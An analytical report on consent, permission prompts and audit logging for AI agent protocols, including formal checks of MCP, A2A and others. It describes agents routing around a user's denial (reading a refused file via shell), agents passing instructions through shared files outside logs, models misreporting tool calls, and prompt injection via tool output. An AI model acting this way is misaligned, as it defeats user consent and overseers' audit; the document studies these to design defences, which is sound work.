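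Even disclosure is only partly observable, because the law has several standards for what a person should be told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. A protocol can require a fixed list of fields, such as the amount and the recipient, which might satisfy either of the first two standards. Under the third, a hotel prompt should tell a user who can't climb stairs that the hotel has no lift.

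*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges autonomous authorisation as the test of consent in clinical research, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers consider consent legitimate if the person had a fair opportunity to understand, even if they failed to use it. A protocol could meet this standard much more easily, because a designer can specify clear text, enough time and a working "Refuse" button. But the encyclopedia also reports the objection that a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again. By the same reasoning, a company whose logs are full of one-second approvals should change its prompts.

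### Approval fatigue

People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe.

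Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the fall, but testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in finding a low refusal rate.

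People can do better with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described consequences, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and refused about 60% of the seven that went beyond the task. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because an unrequested lounge pass is not a dangerous command.

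A prompt can be worded so that even an attentive user can't understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports are in both groups). The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often prompts fail.

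The time a user spends on an acceptance screen is better evidence that they did not understand the terms than that they did. Kadaboina once built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted, and the median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds, which is too short to read a contract. A time of four minutes would be much weaker evidence that the user had read it, because they may have left the room.

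Past approvals are also poor evidence of what a user wants. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If a host turned 50 hurried approvals into a standing rule, it would keep allowing actions that the user may never have properly considered.

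### Consent to a whole class

A user can avoid most prompts by approving a class of actions in advance, but then has to decide about actions that nobody has yet proposed. Medicine has the same difficulty. Since 2018, US federal rules have let people who donate blood for one study agree to its use in any future study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually object when patients permit whatever the doctor considers appropriate. But Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously leave all treatment decisions to a doctor, as long as the patient understands that the permission does this.

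When a user approves "arrange my trip", nobody can list the steps in advance, because the agent chooses them as it works. The user can still understand a limit. If the approval covers one hotel payment of up to $60, the user only has to consider the worst case, which is losing $60 on a bad room. The worst case for "arrange my trip" is anything the agent's rights allow.

A class can also be much wider than it looks. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users have a rule that allows every command starting with `python`, which is practically the same as allowing any program. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

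Yan compared approval of each action with two ways of reducing prompts. In one group, a language model reviewed the actions, let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. In another, participants set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

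| | Approving each action | Automatic review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 142 of 238 | 166 of 308 | 97 of 245 |

The participants' own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer than per-action approval did (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about.

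Selection may explain part of that high approval rate, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it. It can't explain the whole result, though, since the 97 blocked actions include those blocked by "never" rules. Yan also recruited some participants only for the group with its own rules, so assignment was not fully random.

People can validly consent to an action they didn't request. All 31 participants in that group who saw the prompt let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have thought it was a good idea. Yan measured whether people kept the agent to its task, not whether they understood what they approved.

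Someone also has to decide which tools belong to each class. Yan separately tested a language model that classified tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. With simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those outside it. None of these tools had a deliberately misleading description, as an attacker's tool might.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that offered little transparency or control. None of the proposed systems fully combined low user effort, formally defined policies and predictable enforcement.

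Automatic review may protect users better while asking for their consent less often. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. This is an improvement if consent exists only to protect people from harm, but users give up the individual decisions, which is a loss if consent exists so that people can decide for themselves.

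Users may choose to leave approvals to the classifier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such waivers are fairly easy to reconcile with autonomy if the person can take them back, and Claude Code users can return to manual approval. But someone who starts a session under a new default has not obviously waived anything. The full consent condition would hold only if the host recorded the user's own approval of the class "whatever the classifier allows".

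Doctors also require more thorough consent when the stakes are higher. A patient can consent to a blood draw with little more than an outstretched arm, while surgery requires a detailed explanation. For agents, this favours broad permission for actions the user can undo and a separate, informative prompt for those the user can't. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly proposes that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

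Refusals can be too narrow, just as approvals can be too broad. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another route after a user denies a request. If the user refuses to let the file tool read notes.txt, the agent might print the file with a shell command under an earlier approval. The log would then show that the user refused one call and approved another, although the user had meant to protect the file.

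### People whom nobody asked

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a dinner, and the assistant finds a friend's allergy in the user's messages and tells the restaurant. The user has approved this, but the friend has not. The rule on who must approve a call includes the data's owner, but the user owns the message, so the rule does not require approval from the friend it describes. In Yan's study, participants approved 48 of 101 prompts to let the agent read private messages, which normally also contain other people's words.

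Requiring approval from everyone a message mentions would stop most email and spread approval fatigue to people who don't use the agent. Sometimes the request itself would cause harm. For example, asking someone to approve a message about their own surprise party would reveal the surprise.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers an alternative. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed the theory in temporal logic. Slightly simplified, their condition for a message m sent in context c is:

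```
Send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ Contains(m, q, t) ⇒
      (∃ n ∈ Permits(c)   : n(p₁, p₂, q, t))
    ∧ (∀ n ∈ Restricts(c) : n(p₁, p₂, q, t))
```

Here p₁ sends p₂ a message that contains information of type t about person q. At least one permissive norm must allow the flow, and the flow must satisfy every restrictive norm. For example, a permissive norm might let whoever books a dinner tell the restaurant about a guest's allergy, while a restrictive norm might forbid the restaurant from telling an insurer. Both norms protect the guest without a consent prompt.

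A norm can also refer to the past or the future. For example, a rule might say that a doctor may inform an employer only if the patient has agreed. Consent is then one possible condition among several. Barth and colleagues used the logic to express provisions of US privacy laws on health, children's data and finance.

The main objection is that someone must supply the norms. Hospitals and banks have laws to draw on, but nobody has settled what one company's assistant may tell another's. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would fail users who book through a specialist travel service and those who never want to share their passport details. If users write their own norms, they face the same difficulty as Yan's participants. If a language model infers the norms, hostile text may influence the result.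 Established norms can also be unfair, and a protocol that enforced them would preserve the unfairness.

The formula also depends on facts that a protocol can't easily check. A server can falsely identify itself as a restaurant, and a program may fail to label a sentence about avoiding peanuts as medical information. Contextual integrity therefore needs verified roles and reliable labels, although its rule does at least cover people outside the conversation.

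### Agents that agree for their users

US law allows software to make a contract without anyone reading the terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the Act, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two parties' software agents can make a contract by dealing with each other, without any person knowing what the agents did or reading the terms they reached.

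Kadaboina writes in summary that such contracts bind the human principal even without their awareness, which goes further than the text of Section 14. That section removes one objection to a contract, that no human knew about it. The law that otherwise applies still determines the terms, and a different section covers whether an electronic act counts as a particular person's.

Under the Act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. In effect, the user gives very broad consent by deploying the agent. When a person deals directly with someone else's software, section 14 expressly covers actions that the person is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. It has no similar wording about freedom or knowledge for deals between two agents. An agent's agreement can therefore be legally effective even if the user has not autonomously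 authorised its terms.

The Act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if they act promptly and have not benefited. It has no similar rule for a bad bargain made by the user's own agent, which falls under ordinary contract law.

In Anumati, the agent itself marks whether it understood each clause of a service's terms. Kadaboina lists understanding as "verified" in a comparison with ordinary acceptance, but later acknowledges that it is self-attested. The service must block any skill governed by a clause that the agent marks as not understood, which gives a developer who wants the task finished a reason to make the agent mark every clause as understood. In the demonstration, a language model did the marking, and Kadaboina warns that two runs could mark the same policy differently.

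Kadaboina argues that even a false entry has some value, because an agent that acknowledged a prohibition and then broke it leaves clearer evidence of bad faith than one that left no record. Such evidence could help a service in a dispute, but it doesn't show that the user knew about the prohibition. Kadaboina also mentions a possible cryptographic proof that the agent processed the text, though producing one would take substantial resources in practice. The proof could confirm that the policy passed through the agent's software, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly or that the user saw it.

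## Audit completeness

Audit completeness requires every action in a defined class to have its own matching record in a log. The class might contain every tool call, delegation and approval. It can't contain writing a record, because each record would then need another. After a disputed payment, an investigator has to work out which agent made it, who permitted it and what the agent had read beforehand. Grants and approvals help with this only if evidence of them survives in the log.

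Zheng and Zhang express the requirement as a comparison of two counters, which must hold in every reachable state:

```
audit_count ≥ msg_count
```

Suppose the host fetches a web page and then reads notes.txt. It writes a record of the fetch, gets no confirmation from the log server, and writes the same record again. The record of the file read never arrives.

| | Message | Record |
|---|---|---|
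| 1 | Fetch the page | Fetch the page |
| 2 | Read notes.txt | Fetch the page |

Both counters equal two, so the formula is true even though the log has no record of the file read. If a log started with 100 meaningless entries, the next 100 messages could go unrecorded and the formula would still be true. The formula still has some use, because a one-to-one matching needs at least as many records as messages. If TLC finds a state with fewer records than messages, the log is incomplete, but passing the check is very little evidence that the log is complete.

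### One record for each action

The host can give every attempted action its own identifier and copy it into the record. Three conditions then replace the counters:

```
Complete      ∀ j : Audited(hist[j]) ⇒ ∃! k : log[k].id = hist[j].id
Truthful      ∀ j, k : log[k].id = hist[j].id ⇒ log[k].fields = hist[j].fields
No invention  ∀ k : ∃ j : Audited(hist[j]) ∧ log[k].id = hist[j].id
```

`Audited` is true of actions in the chosen class, and `∃!` means "there is exactly one". No two actions may share an identifier, because one record could then stand for both. If the agent retries a payment, each attempt therefore needs its own identifier in addition to the payment's identifier.

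Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016), in *Correct Audit Logging*, define correctness through information instead of individual records. Their logging specification LS takes a trace τ and returns the information that the log L should contain. Writing X ≤ Y when Y contains at least as much information as X, they define:

```
Complete   LS(τ) ≤ L
Sound      L ≤ LS(τ)
```

A duplicate record does not violate this definition. But if LS returned only the fact "the assistant paid the hotel $60", two such payments would give the same information as one, so the specification has to include an identifier or a time.

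In an emergency, a hospital doctor can "break the glass" to open records that are normally off limits. A logging specification for this case requires the system to record every patient file read after that point, along with who broke the glass. If one patient's data leaks, the hospital can then search the log for everyone who read that patient's files. The specification and the search are separate because nobody knows in advance whose data will leak. A sound and complete log gives the same answer to any such search as an ideal log would. An agent's host could log every file read after untrusted text enters the context.

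### What a record needs to contain

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Agent, tool and final arguments | What the agent did |
| Grant | Whose authority it used, by following each grant's parent up to the user |
| Approvals | Which approval covered the call, and whether the agent had used it before |
| Task and manifest | Whether the approval was for this task and this version of the tool |
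| Context items and their sources | What the model had read before it requested the call |
| Outcome | Whether the call succeeded, and what came back |

Leaving a field out of an audit record makes different actions look alike. Suppose the second agent reads a file in its company's archive, once for its own company and once for a user with no right to the file. If the records omit the grant and the task, they could differ only in their times and identifiers.

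*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a shorter list of record fields from the compliance literature: the agent, the human authoriser, the data and its classification, the operation, the result of the policy check and a timestamp. A record with only these fields would show that Alice authorised a payment, but not whether the agent had used her approval twice. The paper also passes on the advice to create each record when the event occurs, instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task.

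The context takes more storage than any other field. If every call adds one item to the context, copying the whole context into each of 50 records stores 1,275 items. Storing each item once and having the records refer to it reduces this to 50. The record shows what the model had read but not which part of it caused the call.

### Recording before or after the action

A host usually takes an action and records it in two steps, and it can crash between them. If it crashes this way when an assistant is paying a hotel $60, the log may omit a payment that was made or show one that wasn't.

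| Order | Steps before the crash | Log after the crash | The $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act first | Pay | Empty | Spent |
| Record first | Record the intention | Intention | Not spent |
| Record first | Record the intention, then pay | Intention | Spent |

If the host pays before writing a record and crashes in between, the payment has no record and the auditor has no reason to look for one. If the host records its intention first, every payment has a record, but that record doesn't show whether the payment went through. Recording first is usually better because someone can see from the unfinished entry which payment to check. After restarting, the host can ask the payment service about the identifier in that entry and add a record of the outcome.

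The invariant for this order is:

```
∀ j : Audited(hist[j]) ⇒ ∃ i < j : hist[i] = RecordIntention(hist[j].id)
```

`RecordIntention` must mean that the record is in storage that survives a crash. A requirement that every intention eventually receives an outcome needs a deadline, as the re-consent rule does, so that the operator can raise an alarm when it passes.

Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues call a trace "ideally instrumented" if its log is sound and complete after every step, and they show that this is a safety property. The result requires that a finite part of the trace always determines what belongs in the log. A rule to log every file read that the user never approves does not meet this requirement, because the user might still approve the read later.

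Neither order in the table meets this ideal if the specification covers only completed payments. Acting first leaves the log briefly incomplete, while recording first makes it unsound because it lists a payment that has not happened. The alternative is to make the action and its record one indivisible step. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (2025) does this for shared memory by logging each access to a value in the same step as the access itself, so an auditor can find every effective read. A host can't combine an entry in its own log with a payment at another company in this way.

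Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers, has a rule for unfinished entries. Certification authorities can log a "precertificate" before issuing a certificate. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), signing a precertificate expresses a binding intent to issue the certificate. Anyone who sees the precertificate may presume that the certificate exists, and a wrongly issued precertificate counts as a wrongly issued certificate.

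An agent protocol could likewise presume that an agent carried out every recorded intention until someone shows otherwise. This would suit assigning responsibility but would be awkward for spending limits, because an unfinished $60 payment would count against the limit even though the agent may still have the money.

### What hash chains and trees detect

Completeness is easy to confuse with other guarantees about a log, although each can fail while the others hold.

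| Guarantee | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every audited action has its own record | Nobody recorded a file read |
| Truthfulness | The record describes the action correctly | The record gives $60 for a payment of $600 |
| Tamper evidence | An auditor can detect later changes | An administrator alters an old record unnoticed |
| Availability | An auditor can obtain the records | The only copy was on a disk that failed |

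Hash chains and Merkle trees provide tamper evidence. Suppose a log has three records: fetching a page (r₁), reading notes.txt (r₂) and fetching an attacker's address (r₃). In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

```
h₁ = H(r₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)
```

If somebody later changes r₂, h₂ and h₃ change too. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of h₃ from before the change, because whoever controls the log can recompute the whole chain. Checking one old record also means working through the chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one event's presence among 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, compared with 3 KB with the paper's tree.

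A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. If the log also has a fourth record, the delivery of the summary to the user, the tree in Certificate Transparency's format is:

```
a = H(0, r₁)    b = H(0, r₂)    c = H(0, r₃)    d = H(0, r₄)
g = H(1, a, b)                  h = H(1, c, d)
root = H(1, g, h)
```

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off an inner node as a record. To prove that r₃ is in the log, the operator supplies d and g. The auditor computes c from r₃, then h, then the root, and compares the result with the root the operator signed. To prove that the log has only grown since it held two records, the operator supplies h. The old root was g, so H(1, g, h) must equal the new root. In a log of 80 million records, a proof that one is present contains at most 27 hashes.

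These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach note that an operator who knows that nobody will audit an event can tamper with it undetected. In their design, anyone who adds an event must immediately pass the signed root to an auditor, so they can't later help the operator rewrite it. Auditors must also compare roots, because an operator could show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem outside their specification and treat each log as a trusted third party.

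### Events that nobody recorded

In one run, the assistant fetches a page. In another, it fetches the same page and also reads notes.txt, but the host doesn't record the read. The two runs produce identical logs, with identical hashes, signatures and roots, so any check computed from the log alone must give the same result for both.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) generalizes this argument to show that the entries a party submits about itself can't establish that it committed no violation, even if they are signed, hash-chained and independently checkpointed. A claim of no violation is easier to disprove, since one authenticated action and a complete log of grants can be enough.

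The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agent records. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. With so few cases, the experiment illustrates the argument but gives only a rough measure of how often outside logs succeed.

Crosby and Wallach accept the same limit. They trust clients to follow the rules while adding an event, and guarantee only that nobody can later hide or change it without being detected.

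Gaps in numbering can reveal missing records if someone other than the log's author assigns the numbers. If the payment service numbers each payment and the host's log lists numbers 1, 2 and 4, an auditor knows that payment 3 is missing. If the host assigns a number only when it writes a record, an unrecorded payment never gets a number and so leaves no gap.

In Anumati, an agent records its decision on each attempted action in an adherence event. Kadaboina requires an event even for a refused attempt, since a refusal without one looks like a silent failure. Each event refers to the previous one, so if an event is lost on its way to the service, the next one reveals the gap. This method can't detect the loss of the last event, which has no successor, or the absence of an event that the agent never created. The check is fast, taking a median of 0.265 milliseconds for a trail of 1,000 events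 on a laptop, without network delays or signature checks.

### Evidence from outside the agent

One remedy is a mediator, a component through which every audited action must pass. The proxy in Patil's SentinelAgent checks each call against a list of permitted operations. It could also store the intention before forwarding the call, so the agent could not make a call without leaving a record. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the proxy. An agent with command-line access, for example, could read notes.txt directly.

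The file server can close that route if it alone can open the file and it refuses any call c without a signed receipt from the log:

```
Accept(c) ⇒ Signed(c.receipt, log) ∧ c.receipt.id = c.id
```

Certificate Transparency relies on similar pressure. A log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and browsers can reject certificates without one. This is intended to eventually make certification authorities log every certificate they issue. The timestamp is only a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, so somebody still has to check later that the entry was added. If it wasn't, the timestamp is evidence against the log.

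A mandatory receipt also makes the log a point of failure. When the log server is down, the operator must either stop the agents or let them act without records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* argues that earlier work focused on making logs immutable, and asks whether logs also stay complete and fast under real load.

The software that executes the model's tool calls can also act as a mediator. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), it issues exactly one signed receipt per call and compares the receipts with what the model tells the user. The comparison exposes calls the model invented or left out, as well as false details, such as claiming five search results when the tool returned three. The receipts can't expose a fault in the software that issues them.

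Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues put the logging inside the program. Their tool automatically rewrites a program so that it produces the required log, even if its developer tried to evade logging. They trust the compiler, the rewriting tool and the environment in which the program runs. They applied the method to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. A developer could rewrite a host's code in this way, since a model's request has no effect until the host carries it out. Earlier work covered systems whose parts run at the same time. *Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) added logging rules that depend on an event not having happened. For example, a rule could record a file read only if no approval came before it.

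When two companies are involved, each can keep its own record of a call. Comparing the two logs gives four cases:

| Host's log | File server's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Record | The call took place |
| Record | No record | The call never arrived, or the server left it out |
| No record | Record | The host left it out, or someone else used its credential |
| No record | No record | There was no call, or both left it out |

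This method fails in the last row because comparing records can't reveal a call that both companies hide. Kadaboina recommends that both sides keep copies of the consent records and acknowledges that signatures can't detect a change the two sides make together. The comparison also needs a common identifier, which a shared ledger doesn't supply automatically, and must allow for calls still in transit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which lets several companies verify records without a single custodian but does not solve the problem of correlating them.

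In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the receiver of an agent's action issues a receipt attesting to it, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account. But if the agent's owner asks the log for all of the agent's receipts, the log's operator can leave some out without the owner knowing. The owner can download and search the full log instead, but this takes a lot of resources. Alternatively, receivers can submit each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding it requires all of their operators to collude.

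### Checking rules against an incomplete log

Suppose every payment needs the user's prior approval, and the log contains a payment but no approval. If the log records every approval, the payment broke the rule. If some approvals are on another company's server, the auditor can't yet tell. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, therefore let each basic fact be true, false or unknown. They describe four kinds of gap, which all occur with agents:

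| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Whether a trip was for business requires human judgement |
| Future | The deadline for a refund has not passed |
| Spatial | Another company's log contains the approval |
| Past | The log may lack some earlier events altogether |

Their algorithm, `reduce(L, φ)`, checks as much of a rule φ as the log L allows and returns the part that remains. Suppose that every payment must have an approval and a business purpose, and the log contains one approved payment, p₁:

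```
φ              ∀ payment x : Approved(x) ∧ Business(x)
L              Approved(p₁) is true, Business(p₁) is unknown
reduce(L, φ)   Business(p₁) ∧ (∀ payment x ≠ p₁ : Approved(x) ∧ Business(x))
```

A person can settle whether p₁ was for business. The second part covers payments not yet in the log, so the algorithm does not treat a missing record as proof that no payment occurred. New information can change an unknown to true or false but never reverses a settled answer.

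Garg and colleagues applied the method to HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They estimate that a program could check every condition in 17 of the law's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. If the log is complete up to a given time, the algorithm finds violations of safety properties as early as possible. But it treats the recorded facts as correct, so a false record of an approval would let a violation pass.

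### What never reaches a protocol log

A protocol log covers only what passes through the protocol. An MCP log can record that the host called a tool, but not which other services the tool's server then contacted. An A2A log can contain a task and its result without the receiving agent's internal steps. Software that connects two protocols may also take actions that neither log records.

Agents can communicate without sending each other protocol messages. If two of them can write to the same folder, one can leave instructions in a file for the other. An MCP log would show an ordinary write and an ordinary read if both went through an MCP server, and nothing if the agents used the command line.

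A claim of completeness has to state which actions it covers and where they are observed. A mediator can support the claim that an audit log includes every call a particular file server accepted. Showing that the log includes everything the agent did would also require records from the operating system, the network and every other company involved.

### Privacy and deletion

The fields investigators need also make the log dangerous to keep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details from access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) calls for access control, data minimisation and limits on how long operators keep receipts.

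The soundness condition gives data minimisation a precise meaning because it prohibits logging anything beyond the specification. If the specification requires only a file's name and hash, copying the file into the log violates soundness. But someone has to choose the specification before knowing what an investigator will need.

Deletion seems to conflict with an append-only log. One way around this is to put only a hash in the log and keep the content elsewhere:

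```
log record      H(random number, content)
other storage   random number, content
```

The operator can later delete the content and the random number without breaking the chain. If the hash didn't include the random number, anyone could test guesses at the content, such as every possible phone number, against the hash. After deletion, the log can still show that the agent read a document and under which grant. It can't show whether the document contained a hidden instruction, so an investigator may lose the evidence needed to explain what the agent did next. The remaining fields can also be sensitive, for example if they show repeated bookings at a cancer clinic.

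Crosby and Wallach's tree also supports deletion under an agreed rule. Each node can summarise the records below it, for example by storing the date when the last of their retention periods ends. After that date, the operator can replace the whole branch with its hash, and an auditor can verify that no record was deleted early. If a person asks for earlier deletion, somebody has to authorise an exception and log it without repeating the deleted data.

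## What formal checking has found in existing protocols

All five protocols that Zheng and colleagues examined fail the check on audit completeness, but none of them requires a full audit trail, so the failures do not break any of the protocols' own binding rules. Whether such a failure is a flaw depends on where the requirement came from. Zheng and colleagues therefore built their tool, AgentThread, to link each check to the passage that supports it in the protocol's documents, or to record that no such passage exists.

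### From a sentence to a test

MCP's rule that servers must sanitise tool outputs shows how AgentThread works. The researchers first collect the protocol's documents and rank them by authority, with the specification's text first, followed by the machine-readable schema, library code and then examples. If two documents disagree and the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict, the researchers record an ambiguity.

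AgentThread then extracts the clauses that affect behaviour or security. Fixed rules find words such as MUST and SHOULD, and machine assistance handles questions of interpretation, such as which party a clause binds. The record for the sanitising rule contains its level (MUST), its location, the party it binds (servers) and a flag showing whether it is ambiguous. AgentThread extracted 37 records from MCP but only eight from IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. It rejects any record whose source passage isn't in the document, which catches invented clauses but not clauses that it missed or misunderstood.

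A second type of record describes a step in the protocol. For the Snyk attack, the record for reading a local file is, slightly shortened:

```
actor     agent host
trigger   invoke file tool
reads     model context, tool capabilities
writes    local_file_read := TRUE
level     not specified
action    ReadLocalFile
```

A compiler turns this record into a TLA+ action called `ReadLocalFile`, which sets `local_file_read` to true. The record doesn't limit which text in the model's context may lead to the step, so the action doesn't either. A third type of record contains the property to check, here content integrity, and whether the protocol requires it.

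TLC then looks for a run that breaks the property. For content integrity, it finds one in which a compromised tool response becomes part of the system's control state. A hand-written adapter tests whether real software behaves the same way by translating the run's actions into calls to the library and checking the property after each call. In this test, MCP's library passed the five injection texts through unchanged.

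Some traces can't run on real software. If a library has no function for requesting consent, for example, the adapter has nothing to call. In such cases, Zheng and colleagues inspect the library's source code or data types and record that the mechanism is absent.

### What counts as a violation

Each property has one of four labels:

| Label | Basis in the protocol's documents | Meaning of a failed check |
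|---|---|---|
| Mandated | A MUST | The protocol's own standard is broken |
| Recommended | A SHOULD or best-practice advice | Developers may leave out a recommended control |
| Framework hardening | None, since the researchers consider the control necessary | The design lacks a control |
| Layer completeness | None, since a whole layer of the architecture lacks rules | The design has a structural gap |

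Zheng and colleagues use the term non-conformance only for the first row. A developer who ignores a SHOULD for a good reason still conforms to the specification, as does one who omits something the specification never required.

A counterexample gets a further label for its cause. The specification may permit the bad run, the library may permit something the specification forbids, or both may permit it. Two more labels cover results that don't establish a fault in the protocol:

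- A model error means that the model allowed a step that no source supports, such as a closed session reopening by itself.
- An ambiguity means that the text doesn't settle what should happen.

When a clause is ambiguous, the model includes every reading, and TLC checks them all. For example, a specification might state that closing a session "ends access" without specifying whether this happens immediately or when the token expires. The rule on credentials could then hold under the first reading and fail under the second. The counterexample would show that the text is unclear, which is a weaker finding than showing that the text clearly allows the credential to stay valid after the session closes.

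Zheng and colleagues don't report how many counterexamples received either of these labels, so readers can't judge how often the models were wrong. The labels also fit the sanitising rule poorly. MCP's text forbids unsanitised output, so by the definitions above only the library is at fault, but the results list a failure in both the specification and the library. One could also call the rule ambiguous, since MCP never defines "sanitize".

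### The results for five protocols

Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks to each protocol. In this table, "Fails" means a failure in the specification or its model, and "Confirmed" means the researchers also found the failure in the software.

| Check | MCP | A2A | ANP | Agent Communication Protocol | Agent Client Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed messages | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
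| Complete session lifecycle | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Verifiable identity | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | – |
| Manifest bound to its author | Confirmed | Passes | – | Fails | – |
| Credentials end with the session | Confirmed | Confirmed | Fails | Confirmed | Fails |
| Monotone delegation | – | Confirmed | – | Fails | – |
| Content integrity | Confirmed | – | – | Fails | Fails |
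| Explicit consent | Confirmed | Confirmed | Fails | Confirmed | Fails |
| Audit completeness | Confirmed | Confirmed | Fails | Confirmed | Fails |
| Restrictive behaviour on error | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Safe composition | Fails | Fails | Fails | – | – |

The table lists 35 failures, 12 of them confirmed, and 10 passes. A dash marks the 10 combinations that Zheng and colleagues considered inapplicable or did not check.

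The paper's text lists only two checks that all five protocols fail, audit and credentials, but its table shows that they also all fail the checks on consent and on behaviour after an error.

The paper's tables also differ on which failures were confirmed. The table above shows none for ANP or the Agent Client Protocol, but the paper's summary of its software tests lists two for ANP (consent and audit) and six for the Agent Client Protocol. Including these eight would raise the total from 12 to 20, but the table above marks one of them, about manifests, as not applicable. The 12 are the safest to rely on because both tables include them.

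TLC, the model checker, found violations of 24 invariants across the five single-protocol models, so some of the 35 failures didn't come from model checking and don't have their own counterexample.

| Protocol | Limits in TLC | Invariants violated | Software tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 3 sessions, 3 tools, 8 messages | 7 of 9 | 18, plus 7 on reference servers |
| A2A | 4 agents, 3 rights, 8 messages | 4 of 6 | 13 |
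| ANP | 3 agents, 6 messages | 4 of 7 | 8 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 3 agents, 3 rights, 6 messages | 4 of 6 | 9 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 10 operations | 5 of 7 | 16 |

Nine further tests, on connected protocols, bring the total to 80.

Nine of the 12 confirmed failures concern MCP and A2A. One violates a MUST requirement, three concern controls that MCP only recommends, and five concern controls that the specifications don't mention. For those five, a software test mostly shows that the library lacks a control its specification doesn't require.

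Zheng and colleagues give four examples of binding requirements. ANP meets its two, which are to encrypt messages and verify identities. MCP's requirement to reject unauthorised requests fails in the model, but in practice the HTTP layer underneath compensates. The fourth, a sanitising rule, is the only one that fails in running software.

The columns don't rank the protocols by security. MCP has more clauses to check than the others, and it can't fail the delegation check because it has no delegation. A dash also doesn't rule out a risk. A2A has a dash for content integrity, although the text of an A2A task reaches a language model just as MCP tool output does.

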